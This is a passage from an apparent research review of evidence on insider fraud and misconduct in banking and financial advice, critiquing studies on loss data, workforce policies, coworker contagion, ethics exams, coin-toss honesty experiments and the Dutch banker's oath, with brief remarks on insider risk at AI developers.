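Researchers without access to supervisors' records usually rely on commercial databases of published losses. Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2008), in *The Determinants of Operational Losses*, used one called FIRST, whose compilers use sources such as regulators' announcements, court decisions and customer complaints. Their sample contained 1,159 losses at 157 listed US financial firms between 1980 and 2003. They modelled how the number of losses at each firm each month depended on the firm's finances and the state of the economy.

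Firms with more debt relative to their size had more losses, especially from internal fraud. The coefficient for debt was 7.03 for internal fraud and 3.24 for all other losses. Chernobai and colleagues suggest that a firm short of money spends too little on controls, and that its employees may feel pressure to cheat. Both explanations are plausible, and the second resembles the pressure element of the fraud triangle. But the model contains no measure of controls, so it can't show whether weak controls explain the link between debt and losses.

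More profitable firms also had more internal fraud, though not more losses of other kinds. The paper interprets this as a sign that managers overlook control failures while profits are high, or that there is more money to steal. The causation might also run the other way, since a trader who deliberately misprices positions makes the bank look more profitable until somebody notices.

The abstract of the published version, *The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions* (2011), makes a more direct claim about controls, that most operational losses can be traced to a breakdown of internal control. This claim is based on the contributing factors that the database lists for each loss, which are prone to hindsight bias. After a fraud succeeds, people can nearly always name a control that should have stopped it. As with Cressey's interviews, a comparison group is missing, here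 banks with the same weaknesses but no fraud.

Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2009) compared firms that had losses with firms that had none in a conference presentation of *The Determinants of Operational Risk in Financial Institutions*. Firms with a larger share of auditors on their boards were less likely to have suffered a fraud, but the share of independent directors made no significant difference. The comparison included only 23 firms with losses and 242 without, so a few unusual firms could have produced the result. With larger samples, they found more losses at firms whose chief executives received large bonuses or stock options relative to salary.

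The biggest problem with published loss data is that they leave out most losses. The 2008 paper's 1,159 losses come to about seven per firm over 24 years, while the banks in Curti and Migueis's sample averaged about 240 losses per quarter. Those banks were larger, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

Chernobai and colleagues address this by including the probability that a loss becomes public, which works like a detection rate. If this probability were the same for every firm, comparisons between firms would still be valid. They argue that firms have little choice about what becomes public, because the news nearly always comes from regulators, courts or customers. This resolves the concern that some firms are better at keeping losses quiet. But regulators and journalists may look harder at firms in financial trouble, which would produce a link between debt and recorded fraud even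 if heavily indebted firms had no more fraud than others.

The small number of published losses also limits the analysis. Chernobai and colleagues tried firm fixed effects, found that most were not significant, and dropped them. With about seven losses per firm, lasting differences between firms would be hard to detect, so this result is only weak evidence that there are none. Without fixed effects, the finding about debt rests on comparing different firms, which may differ in many other ways.

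### Fast growth and investment in AI

Controls may also fail to keep up when a company grows quickly. In *Haste Makes Waste*, Frame, McLemore and Mihov found that faster-growing US banking organisations had higher operational losses per dollar of assets and were more likely to have extreme losses. Because losses were measured relative to assets, the result doesn't simply reflect bigger banks losing more. They found the same pattern around mergers and acquisitions, and banks that had grown faster had worse operational losses during the financial crisis.

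A likely explanation is that a fast-growing bank takes on staff, customers and computer systems faster than it can check them. Chernobai and colleagues found more frequent losses at younger firms, which they attribute to weaker internal controls. Both results are worrying for AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are young and have grown very fast. But Frame and colleagues also found that the relation with growth varies between types of loss, so it may not hold equally for insider misconduct.

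McLemore and Mihov (2025) found that banks that invest more in AI have higher operational losses. The additional losses come from external fraud, client matters and system failures, so they are not evidence that AI helps bank staff steal. The study also covers companies that use AI, whereas employees of frontier AI developers have access to much more dangerous things than a bank's chatbot.

### Controls that tighten after losses

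If banks tighten controls after losses, as Paredes and Vega assumed in their simulation, the effect of controls would be hard to measure even with perfect records.

Suppose a control halves thefts. Without it, Bank A has 20 thefts a year and Bank B has 8. After a bad year, Bank A adopts the control and its thefts fall to 10, while Bank B does nothing and stays at 8. Anyone who then compares the two banks will find more thefts at the bank with the control.

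Fixed effects solve this problem, because they compare Bank A with its own past. They don't help if something else at Bank A changed at the same time:

| What happened at Bank A | Thefts before | Thefts after | True effect of the control | Apparent effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It always had a high rate of theft | 20 | 10 | Halves thefts | Halves thefts |
| It had one unlucky year, then returned to normal | 20 | 10 | None | Halves thefts |
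| It hired many careless managers, which would have tripled thefts | 10 | 15 | Halves thefts | Raises thefts by half |

A bank that tightens its controls after an unlucky year will usually have fewer losses the next year, whether or not the controls work, while one that tightens them because it expects trouble may have more. Fixed effects, which compare each bank with its own past, also can't show the effect of a control that didn't change during the study period, such as a two-person approval rule that the bank has always had.

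Another common remedy is to relate this year's losses to last year's controls, which this year's losses cannot have caused. But a long-lasting underlying problem may have caused both. Curti and Migueis found that a bank's total losses help to predict its future losses for up to three years, so a one-year lag is probably too short. A researcher can also hold past losses constant, as Curti and Migueis did when they tested supervisors' findings. But past losses already reflect the bank's long-standing controls, so this method may hide much of the benefit of those controls.

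It isn't clear how strongly banks react to large losses. Curti and Migueis found that banks tend to have lower losses from system failures after unusually severe ones, and they suggest this is because banks invest in more resilient systems after a large disruption. They found no such pattern for internal fraud. Ellul and Yerramilli looked at the banks whose shares suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. These banks had weaker risk management than others in the following years and did not strengthen it any faster. The average index of risk management rose sharply across the industry in 2000, and a change in banking law may have been part of the reason.

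Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to isolate changes in risk management that were unrelated to a bank's own circumstances. They predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000, and found that a higher predicted index still went with lower tail risk. This method works only if the changes at similar banks had no other connection with the bank's later risk, which is open to doubt because banks of similar size tend to have similar regulators, customers and competitors. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain all of their result.

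A better solution is to study banks that had to change their risk management. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The study covers 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

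They first compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. The risk committees had no effect on risk, and there was weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased it. They then compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it, which were similar but exempt from the law. Neither requirement affected risk in this comparison.

Risk fell sharply after the act, but it also fell at banks that did not have to change, so anyone comparing only before and after would have credited the new committees and officers with a general improvement. The average number of times the word "risk" appeared in a bank's annual filing also rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, which is another reason to distrust the word counts that Paredes and Vega used to measure controls.

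Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having a risk committee or a chief risk officer matters, not whether having a good one does. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it may give that person no power. Like Ellul and Yerramilli, they measured risk by share prices, so their result isn't about fraud either. The Federal Reserve's loss records would allow a more relevant but only partial test. Only banks with at least $50 billion in assets had to report their losses, so the records would not cover the smaller banks needed for a comparison on either side of the thresholds. But an economist with access to the records could still compare the large banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer with those that already had one, and count the internal frauds at each.

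## Staff treatment, ethics training and coworkers in finance

The studies of bank loss records mostly measured the status of risk managers or the opinions of examiners. Other economists have asked whether well-treated employees cost their banks less money, and whether ethics training or honest colleagues make people behave better. The best evidence is about financial advisers in the US, because regulators publish each adviser's employment history and disciplinary record. Advisers with a record of misconduct are far more likely than others to offend, and misconduct seems to spread between coworkers. The evidence that treating staff well reduces insider fraud is much weaker.

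### Workforce policies and operational losses

*Workforce Policies and Operational Risk* (Curti, Fauver and Mihov, 2023) scored large banks each year on their "socially responsible workforce policies" and tested whether banks lost less when their scores were higher. It used the Federal Reserve's confidential records of 336,443 losses of at least $20,000 at 26 large bank holding companies between 2002 and 2017. These companies held about three quarters of the industry's assets.

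The score comes from 16 yes-or-no questions that the data company Refinitiv answers from annual reports, company websites and news coverage. Seven are about health and safety, five about training and development, two about diversity, and two about flexible hours and day care. For example, Refinitiv records whether a bank has a policy on skills training and whether it claims to favour promotion from within.

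The "workforce policy" score reflects what a bank tells the public about some of its personnel policies, not how honest its staff are. None of the 16 questions covers background checks, ethics training or whether staff feel safe reporting wrongdoing, so a bank could get full marks even if many of its employees stole.

The method also weights policies oddly, giving more points for rare ones than for common ones. As a result, a bank that reports health and safety training for its suppliers gains about five times as many points as one with a policy of training its own staff.

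Curti and colleagues report that a bank whose score is one standard deviation higher has 6.6% lower losses per quarter. This compares each bank with its own average and allows for changes that affected all banks at once. But the figure of 6.6% doesn't fit their other results. The same improvement goes with about 9% fewer losses and a slightly smaller average loss, so the total should fall by more than 9%. Like Curti and Migueis, they probably added one to each amount before taking logarithms, which distorts percentages. (In their data the average logarithm of salary equals the average salary, which makes sense only if they did this.)

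By contrast, their dollar estimate looks too large. They calculate that the improvement saves about $174,000 per quarter for every $1 billion of assets. The average loss is $257,000 per $1 billion, so better workforce policies would eliminate two thirds of operational losses. The median bank, with assets of $160 billion, would save $28 million per quarter, but the median quarterly loss in the sample was only $14 million.

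The estimated saving is so high because the largest 1% of losses account for about 95% of it. Banks with higher scores seem to have fewer losses, but it is hard to say how much money this saves.

### Internal fraud and training

Curti and colleagues found a significant relation for three of the seven types of loss: internal fraud, employment practices, and client matters. The table shows the estimated effect of a score one standard deviation higher.

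| Type of loss | Share of all losses | Change per quarter, per $1 billion of assets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clients, products and business practices | 76.6% | −$167,500 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 14.5% | +$1,300 (not significant) |
| External fraud | 4.1% | −$1,600 (not significant) |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 2.9% | −$3,600 |
| Internal fraud | 1.0% | −$1,900 |
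| Business disruption and system failures | 0.6% | 0 (not significant) |
| Damage to physical assets | 0.4% | −$600 (not significant) |

Client matters account for about 96% of the estimated saving and internal fraud for about 1%. The result for internal fraud is statistically clearer (p = 0.031, against 0.059 for client matters), but the median bank's estimated saving on internal fraud is about $310,000 per quarter, less than the average cost of one case (roughly $457,000). The records contain 5,254 internal frauds, or about four per bank per quarter.

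The lack of any effect on execution and process losses is surprising. Curti and colleagues argue that rested, healthy and well-trained employees make fewer mistakes, and most such mistakes should appear in this category. It includes 118,388 losses, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the result. The savings on client matters may come from something other than fewer mistakes.

When the researchers put all four parts of the score into one regression, only training and development had a significant effect. They attribute the reduction in losses to training. But the effects of the parts are hard to separate, because banks that score well on training usually score well on health and safety too (the correlation is 0.79). For internal fraud, health and safety policies predicted lower losses at least as well as training did.

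This part of the score doesn't measure ethics training either. The most heavily weighted of its five questions asks whether the bank trains its suppliers on environmental, social or governance matters. Bank employees mentioned courses on money laundering and client relationships to the researchers, but the score doesn't record whether a bank offers them.

The relation is also statistically significant only at banks with more staff than the median, which is about 32,000. It is much weaker at smaller banks, the group that an AI developer with a few thousand employees would belong to.

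### Gender equality and sick-leave laws

Better policies might not cause the lower losses. A bank with competent senior managers may write more personnel policies, publicise them better and also avoid mis-selling products. Curti and colleagues controlled for an outside rating of each bank's governance, but such ratings are crude. The researchers are less worried that banks improve their policies after losses, since that would associate better policies with higher losses.

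They used two methods to isolate the effect of the policies. One relies on an instrument, something that influences a bank's policies but has no other connection with its losses. Their instrument was a 2002 index of gender equality in the bank's headquarters state. Banks in more equal states had higher workforce scores, and the part of the score that the index predicted was associated with lower losses.

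This evidence only weakly supports a causal reading. The index never changes, so the researchers could not compare each bank with its own past and had to compare banks in different states. The 26 banks are headquartered in only 16 states, and seven of the banks are in New York. A large New York bank differs from one in Alabama or Utah in many ways besides its personnel policies, including how much trading it does and who its customers are. When the researchers instead used the index for neighbouring states, which they thought less likely to be directly connected with losses, the estimated effect was less than half as large.

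The other method used state laws that require employers to provide paid sick leave. The researchers compared the change in losses at banks whose home state passed such a law with the change at other banks over the same period (difference-in-differences). Lawmakers didn't pass these laws because of bank losses, so the timing should be unrelated to anything else the banks were doing. After a law passed, losses at those banks fell by about $131,000 per $1 billion of assets relative to other banks (p = 0.085).

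This is a better design, but only three of the 26 banks had their headquarters in a state that passed a law, one each in California, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. Rhode Island passed its law in 2017, the last year of the study, so its bank provides only four quarters of data after the law. Dating the laws from when they took effect means Rhode Island drops out, and the result is no longer significant.

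The estimated effect is also too large to believe. It would mean that a sick-leave law cut operational losses by half, even though a state's law covers only people who work in that state and many bank employees probably had paid sick leave already. Comparing the three banks with three similar ones gives an estimated reduction of $265,000 per $1 billion, more than the average loss in the full sample. Trends before the laws did not differ significantly, but with so few banks this check could easily miss a difference. The timing of a single lawsuit settlement at one bank could have produced the whole result.

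Neither method shows that workforce policies reduce losses. The researchers applied both methods only to total losses, so the results provide no causal evidence about internal fraud.

### Workload at a Chinese bank

Staff workload may matter as well as the policies that cover staff. In *The Impact of Workload on Operational Risk*, Xu, Tan and Netessine (2020) studied 1,441 operational risk events over 16 months at a commercial bank in China. The error rate fell as workload rose from a low level, but increased again once workload passed a certain point.

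They attribute the errors of very busy staff to handling too many tasks at once. Staff with little to do instead tended to take risks to improve their performance. Such risk-taking is closer to misconduct than a slip is, though cutting a corner to meet a target is still different from stealing.

A bank that tested only for a straight-line relation between workload and errors could easily miss a U-shaped one. The overworked and underworked teams could cancel each other out, and the bank might wrongly conclude that workload doesn't matter.

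The published version of *The Impact of Workload on Operational Risk* estimates that more flexible staffing would reduce the number of operational risk events by 3.2% to 10%, and that letting employees switch branches or business lines once a quarter would be enough for a significant improvement. These estimates come from applying its fitted relation between workload and events to different staffing rules, which the bank did not try out. Regular moves might also expose fraud, as compulsory leave does, but that benefit would be separate from the one Xu and colleagues estimated.

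### Advisers with a record of misconduct

Studying individuals avoids some of the problems of comparing a few dozen banks. Financial advisers in the US must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator, which publishes their disciplinary records. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015.

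Egan and colleagues counted six of FINRA's 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including criminal cases, regulators' final actions and customer disputes that ended in a settlement. They left out complaints that were pending or that the customer lost or withdrew. By this definition, 0.60% of advisers had a new case of misconduct in an average year, and 7.28% had at least one case on their record.

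Misconduct was far more concentrated among repeat offenders than chance would explain. About 27% of current advisers with a misconduct record had two or more cases, compared with the roughly 2% expected if cases occurred at random. Advisers with a record were also 2.4 percentage points more likely to have a new case than colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Egan and colleagues describe this as five times the average rate.

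The probability of another case fell slowly, from 11% in the first year after an offence to about 4% in the fifth and 1.5% in the ninth. Egan and colleagues recognise that one scheme can lead to complaints in several years, so the early figures may be too high. But this can hardly explain why the rate was still more than twice the average nine years later.

A bank's past losses also predict its future losses, but an individual's record is more useful because an employer can check it before hiring. That check still misses most offenders. The table applies the figures from Egan and colleagues to 10,000 advisers.

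| | Advisers | New cases in a year | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a record | 728 | 21 | 2.8% |
| Without a record | 9,272 | 39 | 0.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |

Advisers with a record of misconduct make up 7% of all advisers and account for about a third of new cases. If the industry banned them all, it would lose about 707 people who would not have offended that year, and about two thirds of the misconduct would continue.

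Most of these cases would not count as internal fraud at a bank. About a quarter of the disputes alleged unsuitable investments and a third alleged misrepresentation or the omission of important facts, while only 7% alleged fraud. The victims were customers, and the adviser's firm often profited too. Egan and colleagues found similar patterns when they counted only clear dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised activity. That kind of misconduct is closer to what an insider at an AI developer might do.

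Firms punished misconduct, but other firms partly undid the punishment by hiring the offenders. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct in a given year had left their jobs by the next year, compared with 19% of other advisers. Of the offenders who lost their jobs, 44% found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to join firms that paid less, employed more people with misconduct records and were slower to dismiss offenders.

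As a result, misconduct rates differed greatly between firms. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Advisers were more than twice as likely to offend if their firm's executives had records. According to *Misconduct and market implications* (2026), honest advisers also change firms, leaving after misconduct at their firm rises and moving to less tolerant ones.

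AI developers have nothing like FINRA's register. A company could hire an engineer without ever learning that another developer had fired them for misusing a model.

### Misconduct among coworkers

If offenders gather at certain firms, an adviser with dishonest colleagues will be more likely to offend even if colleagues don't influence each other. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) used mergers to separate influence from this sorting. When two advisory firms merge, they combine their branches in places where both have one, so advisers end up working with people they didn't choose.

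Suppose that Firm A and Firm B merge, and each has branches in Denver and Tulsa. Firm A's Denver advisers gain colleagues from Firm B with a history of misconduct, while its Tulsa advisers gain colleagues without one. Comparing these two groups removes the effect of everything they share as employees of Firm A, including its pay scheme, rules and reasons for merging.

Dimmock and colleagues found that advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new coworkers had a history of it. In an earlier draft, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) put the increase at 38%. They studied 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011, measuring the new coworkers' record over the three years before the merger and the adviser's own conduct over the three years after it. About 1.8% of advisers committed fraud in those later three years. If the rate was close to this among advisers whose new coworkers had no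 history of misconduct, coworkers with such a history would add about 7 offenders per 1,000 advisers over three years.

The draft also tests several other explanations:

- Chance: the researchers assigned advisers to random branches within their merged firm and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. None of these runs produced an effect as large as the real one.
- Lax supervisors: the effect was almost identical after they removed supervisors from the sample, and allowing for supervisors' own records made no difference.
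- Weak branch controls: the buyer's controls should usually survive a merger, so if controls were the explanation, the effect should mainly appear among advisers from the firm being bought. It was about as large among the buyer's own advisers.
- Local conditions: the effect remained when they compared branches of the same firm in the same county.

This is much stronger causal evidence than the studies of bank-wide policies provide, but it doesn't show how advisers influence each other. Dimmock and colleagues suggest that advisers may learn from colleagues how to cheat and avoid detection, or may adopt their branch's norms. They found some evidence that the effect is stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, which fits either explanation.

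Misconduct could also spread without anyone becoming less honest. If advisers start selling the products that their new colleagues sell, and those products are bad, customers will complain about all of the advisers.

The distinction matters for AI developers. Techniques for cheating customers don't help someone steal model weights, and few engineers have colleagues who have stolen any. But a team could still pick up the idea that security rules don't apply to it.

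In an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers restated the result as an average of 0.59 more cases through coworkers for each case of misconduct. Dismissing an offender may therefore prevent more than the offender's own future cases, unless another firm hires the person and the misconduct spreads there. The draft gives the example of Stratton Oakmont, a fraudulent investment firm. After regulators expelled it from the industry, many of its advisers joined other firms, where their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. FINRA now imposes extra requirements on firms that employ many people from disciplined firms.

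Heather Tookes and Emmanuel Yimfor studied 510 mergers and acquisitions among advisory firms between 2011 and 2020. According to *Employee Misconduct Declines Post-Merger*, a trade article about their work, misconduct disclosures at the acquired firms fell by 17% to 22% in the three years after a deal, largely because offenders left. Many of those offenders continued to offend at a high rate in their next jobs. The decline is compatible with the contagion result, because a merger can reduce misconduct on average by driving offenders out while advisers who end up beside the remaining offenders still behave worse than those who don't.

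### Ethics questions in a licensing exam

The effect of ethics training is hard to measure because employers choose who gets it. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) studied a change that applied to everyone taking the Series 66, an exam many investment advisers take to qualify. The exam has one part on rules and ethics and another on technical material. On 1 January 2010, the weight of the rules and ethics part fell from 80% to 50%.

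Among advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, those who had passed the old version of the exam, which covered more rules and ethics, were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than those who had passed the new one. At the average rate of 0.60% per year that Egan and colleagues found, this would mean about 1.5 fewer offenders per 1,000 advisers each year. If the extra questions caused the difference, they were well worth including.

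The main weakness is that everyone who took the old exam qualified before 2010 and everyone who took the new one qualified later. The later group started after the financial crisis, when firms may have hired different sorts of people. Kowaleski and colleagues argue that differences in who took the exam do not fully explain the result. They think studying for the old exam taught advisers specific rules and also changed their view of what conduct was acceptable.

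Other things about the exams may have changed on the same day. RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010) records that the pass mark for the Series 65, a related exam, rose from 68.5% to 72%. If the Series 66 also became harder to pass, the later group would have been more strictly selected. If stricter selection had any effect, it probably made that group better behaved, so the benefit of the ethics questions could be larger than a quarter.

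The Series 65 would also make a good comparison. Its number of legal and regulatory questions fell only from 45 to 40 out of 130. If the ethics content explains the difference between the two Series 66 groups, people who took the Series 65 before and after 2010 should differ much less.

According to MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works, the old exam made little or no difference to advisers who had already offended or who worked at firms where misconduct was common. Ethics training may therefore have the least effect where employers most need it. This fits the evidence on coworkers, since a few weeks of study would have to outweigh years of seeing what colleagues get away with.

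The result supports requiring staff to learn detailed rules and pass a test on them. It supports a course on general moral principles less strongly, because the exam covered specific practices that the law allows or forbids. AI developers would first have to write many of the equivalent rules, such as when an employee may copy weights or use a model without its safety filters.

### Departures and culture surveys

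Advisers who had taken the more ethics-heavy exam were also more likely to leave employers that had scandals. MIT Sloan reports that they were 6.5% more likely to leave a firm before its scandal broke. Kowaleski and colleagues found that such departures predict future scandals, which suggests that these advisers noticed something wrong before outsiders did.

Banks and regulators use culture surveys to get the same inside knowledge from staff. To test whether a survey predicts misconduct, researchers would have to collect the answers first and count the misconduct afterwards. If they ran the survey after a scandal, staff would rate the culture lower because of the news coverage, and the survey would appear to predict misconduct that was already public. Researchers would also have to allow for staff being afraid to answer candidly, because employees who don't trust their employer may not believe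 that a survey is anonymous.

Departures are harder for an employer to manipulate than survey answers, but people resign for many reasons. Egan and colleagues found that about 19% of advisers without recent misconduct leave their jobs each year. A relative increase of 6.5% would raise this to about 20%. Researchers can detect that difference across thousands of advisers, but nobody could notice it by watching a single firm.

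## Experiments on honesty, oaths and monitoring

The best evidence about financial advisers came from mergers and exam changes that researchers did not arrange, whereas in an experiment they make the change themselves, ideally at random, and watch what people do. Studies of waiters and call-centre workers suggest that monitoring reduces petty theft. Mentioning the Dutch banker's oath to bank advisers seems to improve their advice somewhat, though it isn't clear why. A famous finding that bankers cheat more when they think about their jobs has not held up well.

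### The coin-toss method

People rarely admit to cheating, so researchers need a way to measure it without asking. In the coin-toss method, each participant tosses a coin ten times in private and reports the results online. Participants know beforehand whether heads or tails will pay for each toss. Nobody can check the reports, but an honest group should win about half the time.

Suppose 100 employees make 1,000 tosses between them. About 500 should win, but the employees report 580 wins. They therefore turned about 80 of their 500 losing tosses into wins, a misreporting rate of 16%. Luck alone would seldom move the total by more than about 30, so some of them almost certainly lied.

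The researchers still can't tell who lied. Among 100 honest people, five or six would get eight or more wins by chance, so a report of eight doesn't show that an employee lied. The method also can't show how the lying was spread, which an employer worried about serious fraud would want to know. The 80 false wins could come from 80 people who each added one, or from 16 people who each added five.

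Since there is no chance of getting caught, the test measures honesty in the absence of controls.

### Bankers reminded of their jobs

In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal reported using this method on 128 employees of a large international bank. Before tossing, about half of them answered seven questions about their work, such as their function at the bank. The others answered unrelated questions, such as how much television they watched. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but participants got their money only if they had won at least as much as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

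The idea was that people have several identities, each with its own norms, and follow the norms of whichever one is on their mind. If a bank's culture tolerates dishonesty, thinking about the bank should make its staff less honest.

Bank employees who had answered questions about topics such as television reported winning 51.6% of the time, which is consistent with complete honesty. Those reminded of their jobs reported 58.2%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.033). Cohn and colleagues estimated that 26% of the reminded employees cheated. They found no such increase among employees in other industries who thought about their own jobs, or among students who thought about banks. They concluded that the prevailing culture in banking undermines honesty.

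The economist Jason Collins disputes this reading in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us* (2022). He points out that the bankers who weren't reminded of their jobs were the only honest group in the study. Employees in other industries reported 59.8% wins without any reminder, more than the bankers who were reminded. One could therefore use the same data to argue that bankers are unusually honest unless they are reminded of their jobs. Collins believes neither interpretation and thinks the result is noise.

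The reminder raised the average from 5.16 wins out of ten to 5.82, a difference of 0.66. The sample was small, and the published means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.03 to 1.28, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

There is also some doubt about what the reminder changed. Reminded employees agreed more strongly that social status depends on financial success, and Cohn and colleagues suggest that this materialism made them cheat. But in a separate experiment, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal found that reminding bank staff of their jobs made them take less risk with real money, which does not fit the stereotype of the greedy banker. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argues that the coin-toss data allow another interpretation. As Collins describes it, the payment rule turned the task into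 a contest, and bankers thinking about work may simply be better at playing to win.

### The replication and the dispute over it

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 1,282 people in five groups on three continents. Two groups worked for commercial banks, one in Asia-Pacific and one in the Middle East, and two worked for financial regulators. The table gives the percentage of winning tosses that each group in the two studies reported.

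| Study | Group | People | Not reminded | Reminded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Bank staff | 128 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Original | Employees in other industries | 133 | 59.8 | 55.8 |
| Original | Students (asked about banks) | 222 | 57.9 | 56.4 |
| Replication | Bank staff, Asia-Pacific | 620 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| Replication | Bank staff, Middle East | 148 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Replication | Other employees, Asia-Pacific | 242 | 54.8 | 58.5 |
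| Replication | Regulators' staff, Middle East | 67 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
| Replication | Regulators' staff, Europe | 205 | 52.6 | 52.2 |

Bank staff in the replication cheated a little, but the reminder made no significant difference at either bank. In the Asia-Pacific region, the reminder changed other employees' reports more than bankers' reports, though neither change was significant. Rahwan and colleagues also found no sign that the reminder made bankers more materialistic.

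The replication offered participants about $140 at most, compared with $200 in the original. It also told them that the research was about "norms and attitudes among professionals", while the original had claimed to be about life satisfaction. Rahwan and colleagues tested the effect of this wording on American online workers and found no significant difference. The reminder may not have worked as intended in the Middle East. To check whether participants were thinking about banking, the researchers gave them word fragments that could be completed with banking terms. Bankers there who had been reminded did not find significantly more of these terms than the others, and many wrote "clock" instead of "stock".

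The original researchers object mainly to which banks took part in the replication, according to the Associated Press report *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019). The bank in their own study had been involved in several high-profile legal disputes over its business practices, and they argue that banks with such a history were less likely to let researchers in after the publicity about the 2014 result. They also note that their bank did trading and investment banking, while the banks in the replication were commercial.

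This objection is reasonable, and Rahwan and colleagues raised it themselves. They approached 27 financial institutions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, 14 of these were investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. About 16% of staff at the Asia-Pacific bank and 6% at the Middle Eastern one took part in the survey, according to the form that Rahwan (2019) filed with the journal.

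The objection defends the 2014 result only by narrowing it. If the effect exists only at banks with bad records, the original study can't support a conclusion about "the prevailing business culture in the banking industry". The researchers were more careful in notes published by the University of Zurich, where they said that their results did not show that banking in general has a dishonest culture, because they had not sampled the whole industry. Collins is less sympathetic to a related complaint, that about a third of the Asia-Pacific bankers had heard of this kind of research. He says that publicity for an overhyped result shouldn't shield it from replication. The reminder also had no significant effect on the bankers who hadn't heard of such research.

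Across both banks in the replication, the reminder added 0.12 wins out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.36. This interval excludes the original estimate of 0.66 at banks like these. But the original estimate was so imprecise that the two studies don't differ significantly (p is about 0.11). An average that gives more weight to the more precise study is about 0.2 extra wins out of ten, which could easily be chance.

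There is no good evidence that working in a bank makes people dishonest, though the question remains open for banks with a record of scandal. There is stronger evidence that most people are fairly honest even when lying is safe and profitable. In every group in the table, participants gave up the money on at least four fifths of their losing tosses. Employers with something to hide also tend to refuse to take part in such studies, so the AI developers that let researchers test their staff may be the ones with the least to worry about.

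### The Dutch banker's oath

Cohn and colleagues suggested that banks could encourage honesty with a professional oath, ethics training and well-timed reminders. In support of reminders they cited, among other works, a 2012 paper by Shu and colleagues, which reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. The journal retracted that paper in 2021, after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data.

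The Netherlands was already planning an oath for everyone in finance. Since 2015, Dutch law has required all bank employees to swear or promise, among other things, to put customers' interests first, obey the rules and keep information entrusted to them confidential.

*The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022) tested whether mentioning the oath affects what advisers recommend. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 51 trained people posed as customers at 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each claimed to have €12,000 in savings, to want an €8,000 car and to be considering a loan. Borrowing was a bad idea because the recommended reserve for someone in this position was €3,800, which left €8,200 for the car. But a loan would earn money for the bank.

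At a third of the branches, chosen at random, the customer only described the situation. At another third, the customer first mentioned having heard of the banker's oath and asked what it was for. At the rest, the customer complained that their current bank seemed to care more about its profits than its clients, and asked how this bank protected clients' interests. After each visit, the customer rated how strongly the adviser had recommended the loan and the savings, each on a scale from 0 to 6.

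| What the customer raised first | Branches | Advisers who favoured the loan | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67 | 31 | 46.3% |
| Clients' interests | 67 | 24 | 35.8% |
| The oath | 67 | 20 | 29.9% |

Mentioning the oath reduced the share of advisers who favoured the loan by 16 percentage points (p = 0.036). The question about clients' interests had no significant effect. However, the two reminders differ by only four advisers out of 67, a gap that chance could easily produce. This is too weak to support Weitzel and Kirchler's conclusion that the oath means more to advisers than a general reminder to look after customers.

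The average strength of the advice hardly changed either. On a scale from −6 (entirely for savings) to 6 (entirely for the loan), it moved from −0.36 to −0.55 when the customer mentioned the oath. The main change was that more advisers gave neutral advice, 18% compared with 4.5%. Some advisers who would have pushed the loan apparently became noncommittal, which is an improvement, but a clear recommendation to use the savings would serve the customer better. A group of 122 Dutch policy experts, many of them regulators, had predicted a shift of about 1.5 points, compared with the actual 0.2.

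We can't tell from the study whether the oath itself works, because every adviser had taken it. Almost half of them still favoured the loan when nobody mentioned the oath. To test the oath, the government would have had to introduce it at some banks before others and compare the two groups in the meantime.

It also isn't clear that ethics explains the improvement. A customer who asks about the oath may seem likely to complain, or too well informed to fool. Weitzel and Kirchler asked 130 finance professionals which explanation they found most likely:

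- The customer might file a complaint: 30%
- The adviser feels a moral obligation: 25%
- The question reminds the adviser to act in the customer's interest: 22%
- The customer seems to know about finance: 20%

If the first explanation is right, the question about the oath worked as a control, but the threat of enforcement would be mostly imaginary. The body that enforces the oath ruled on only 21 cases in 2019, when about 87,000 bank employees were bound by it.

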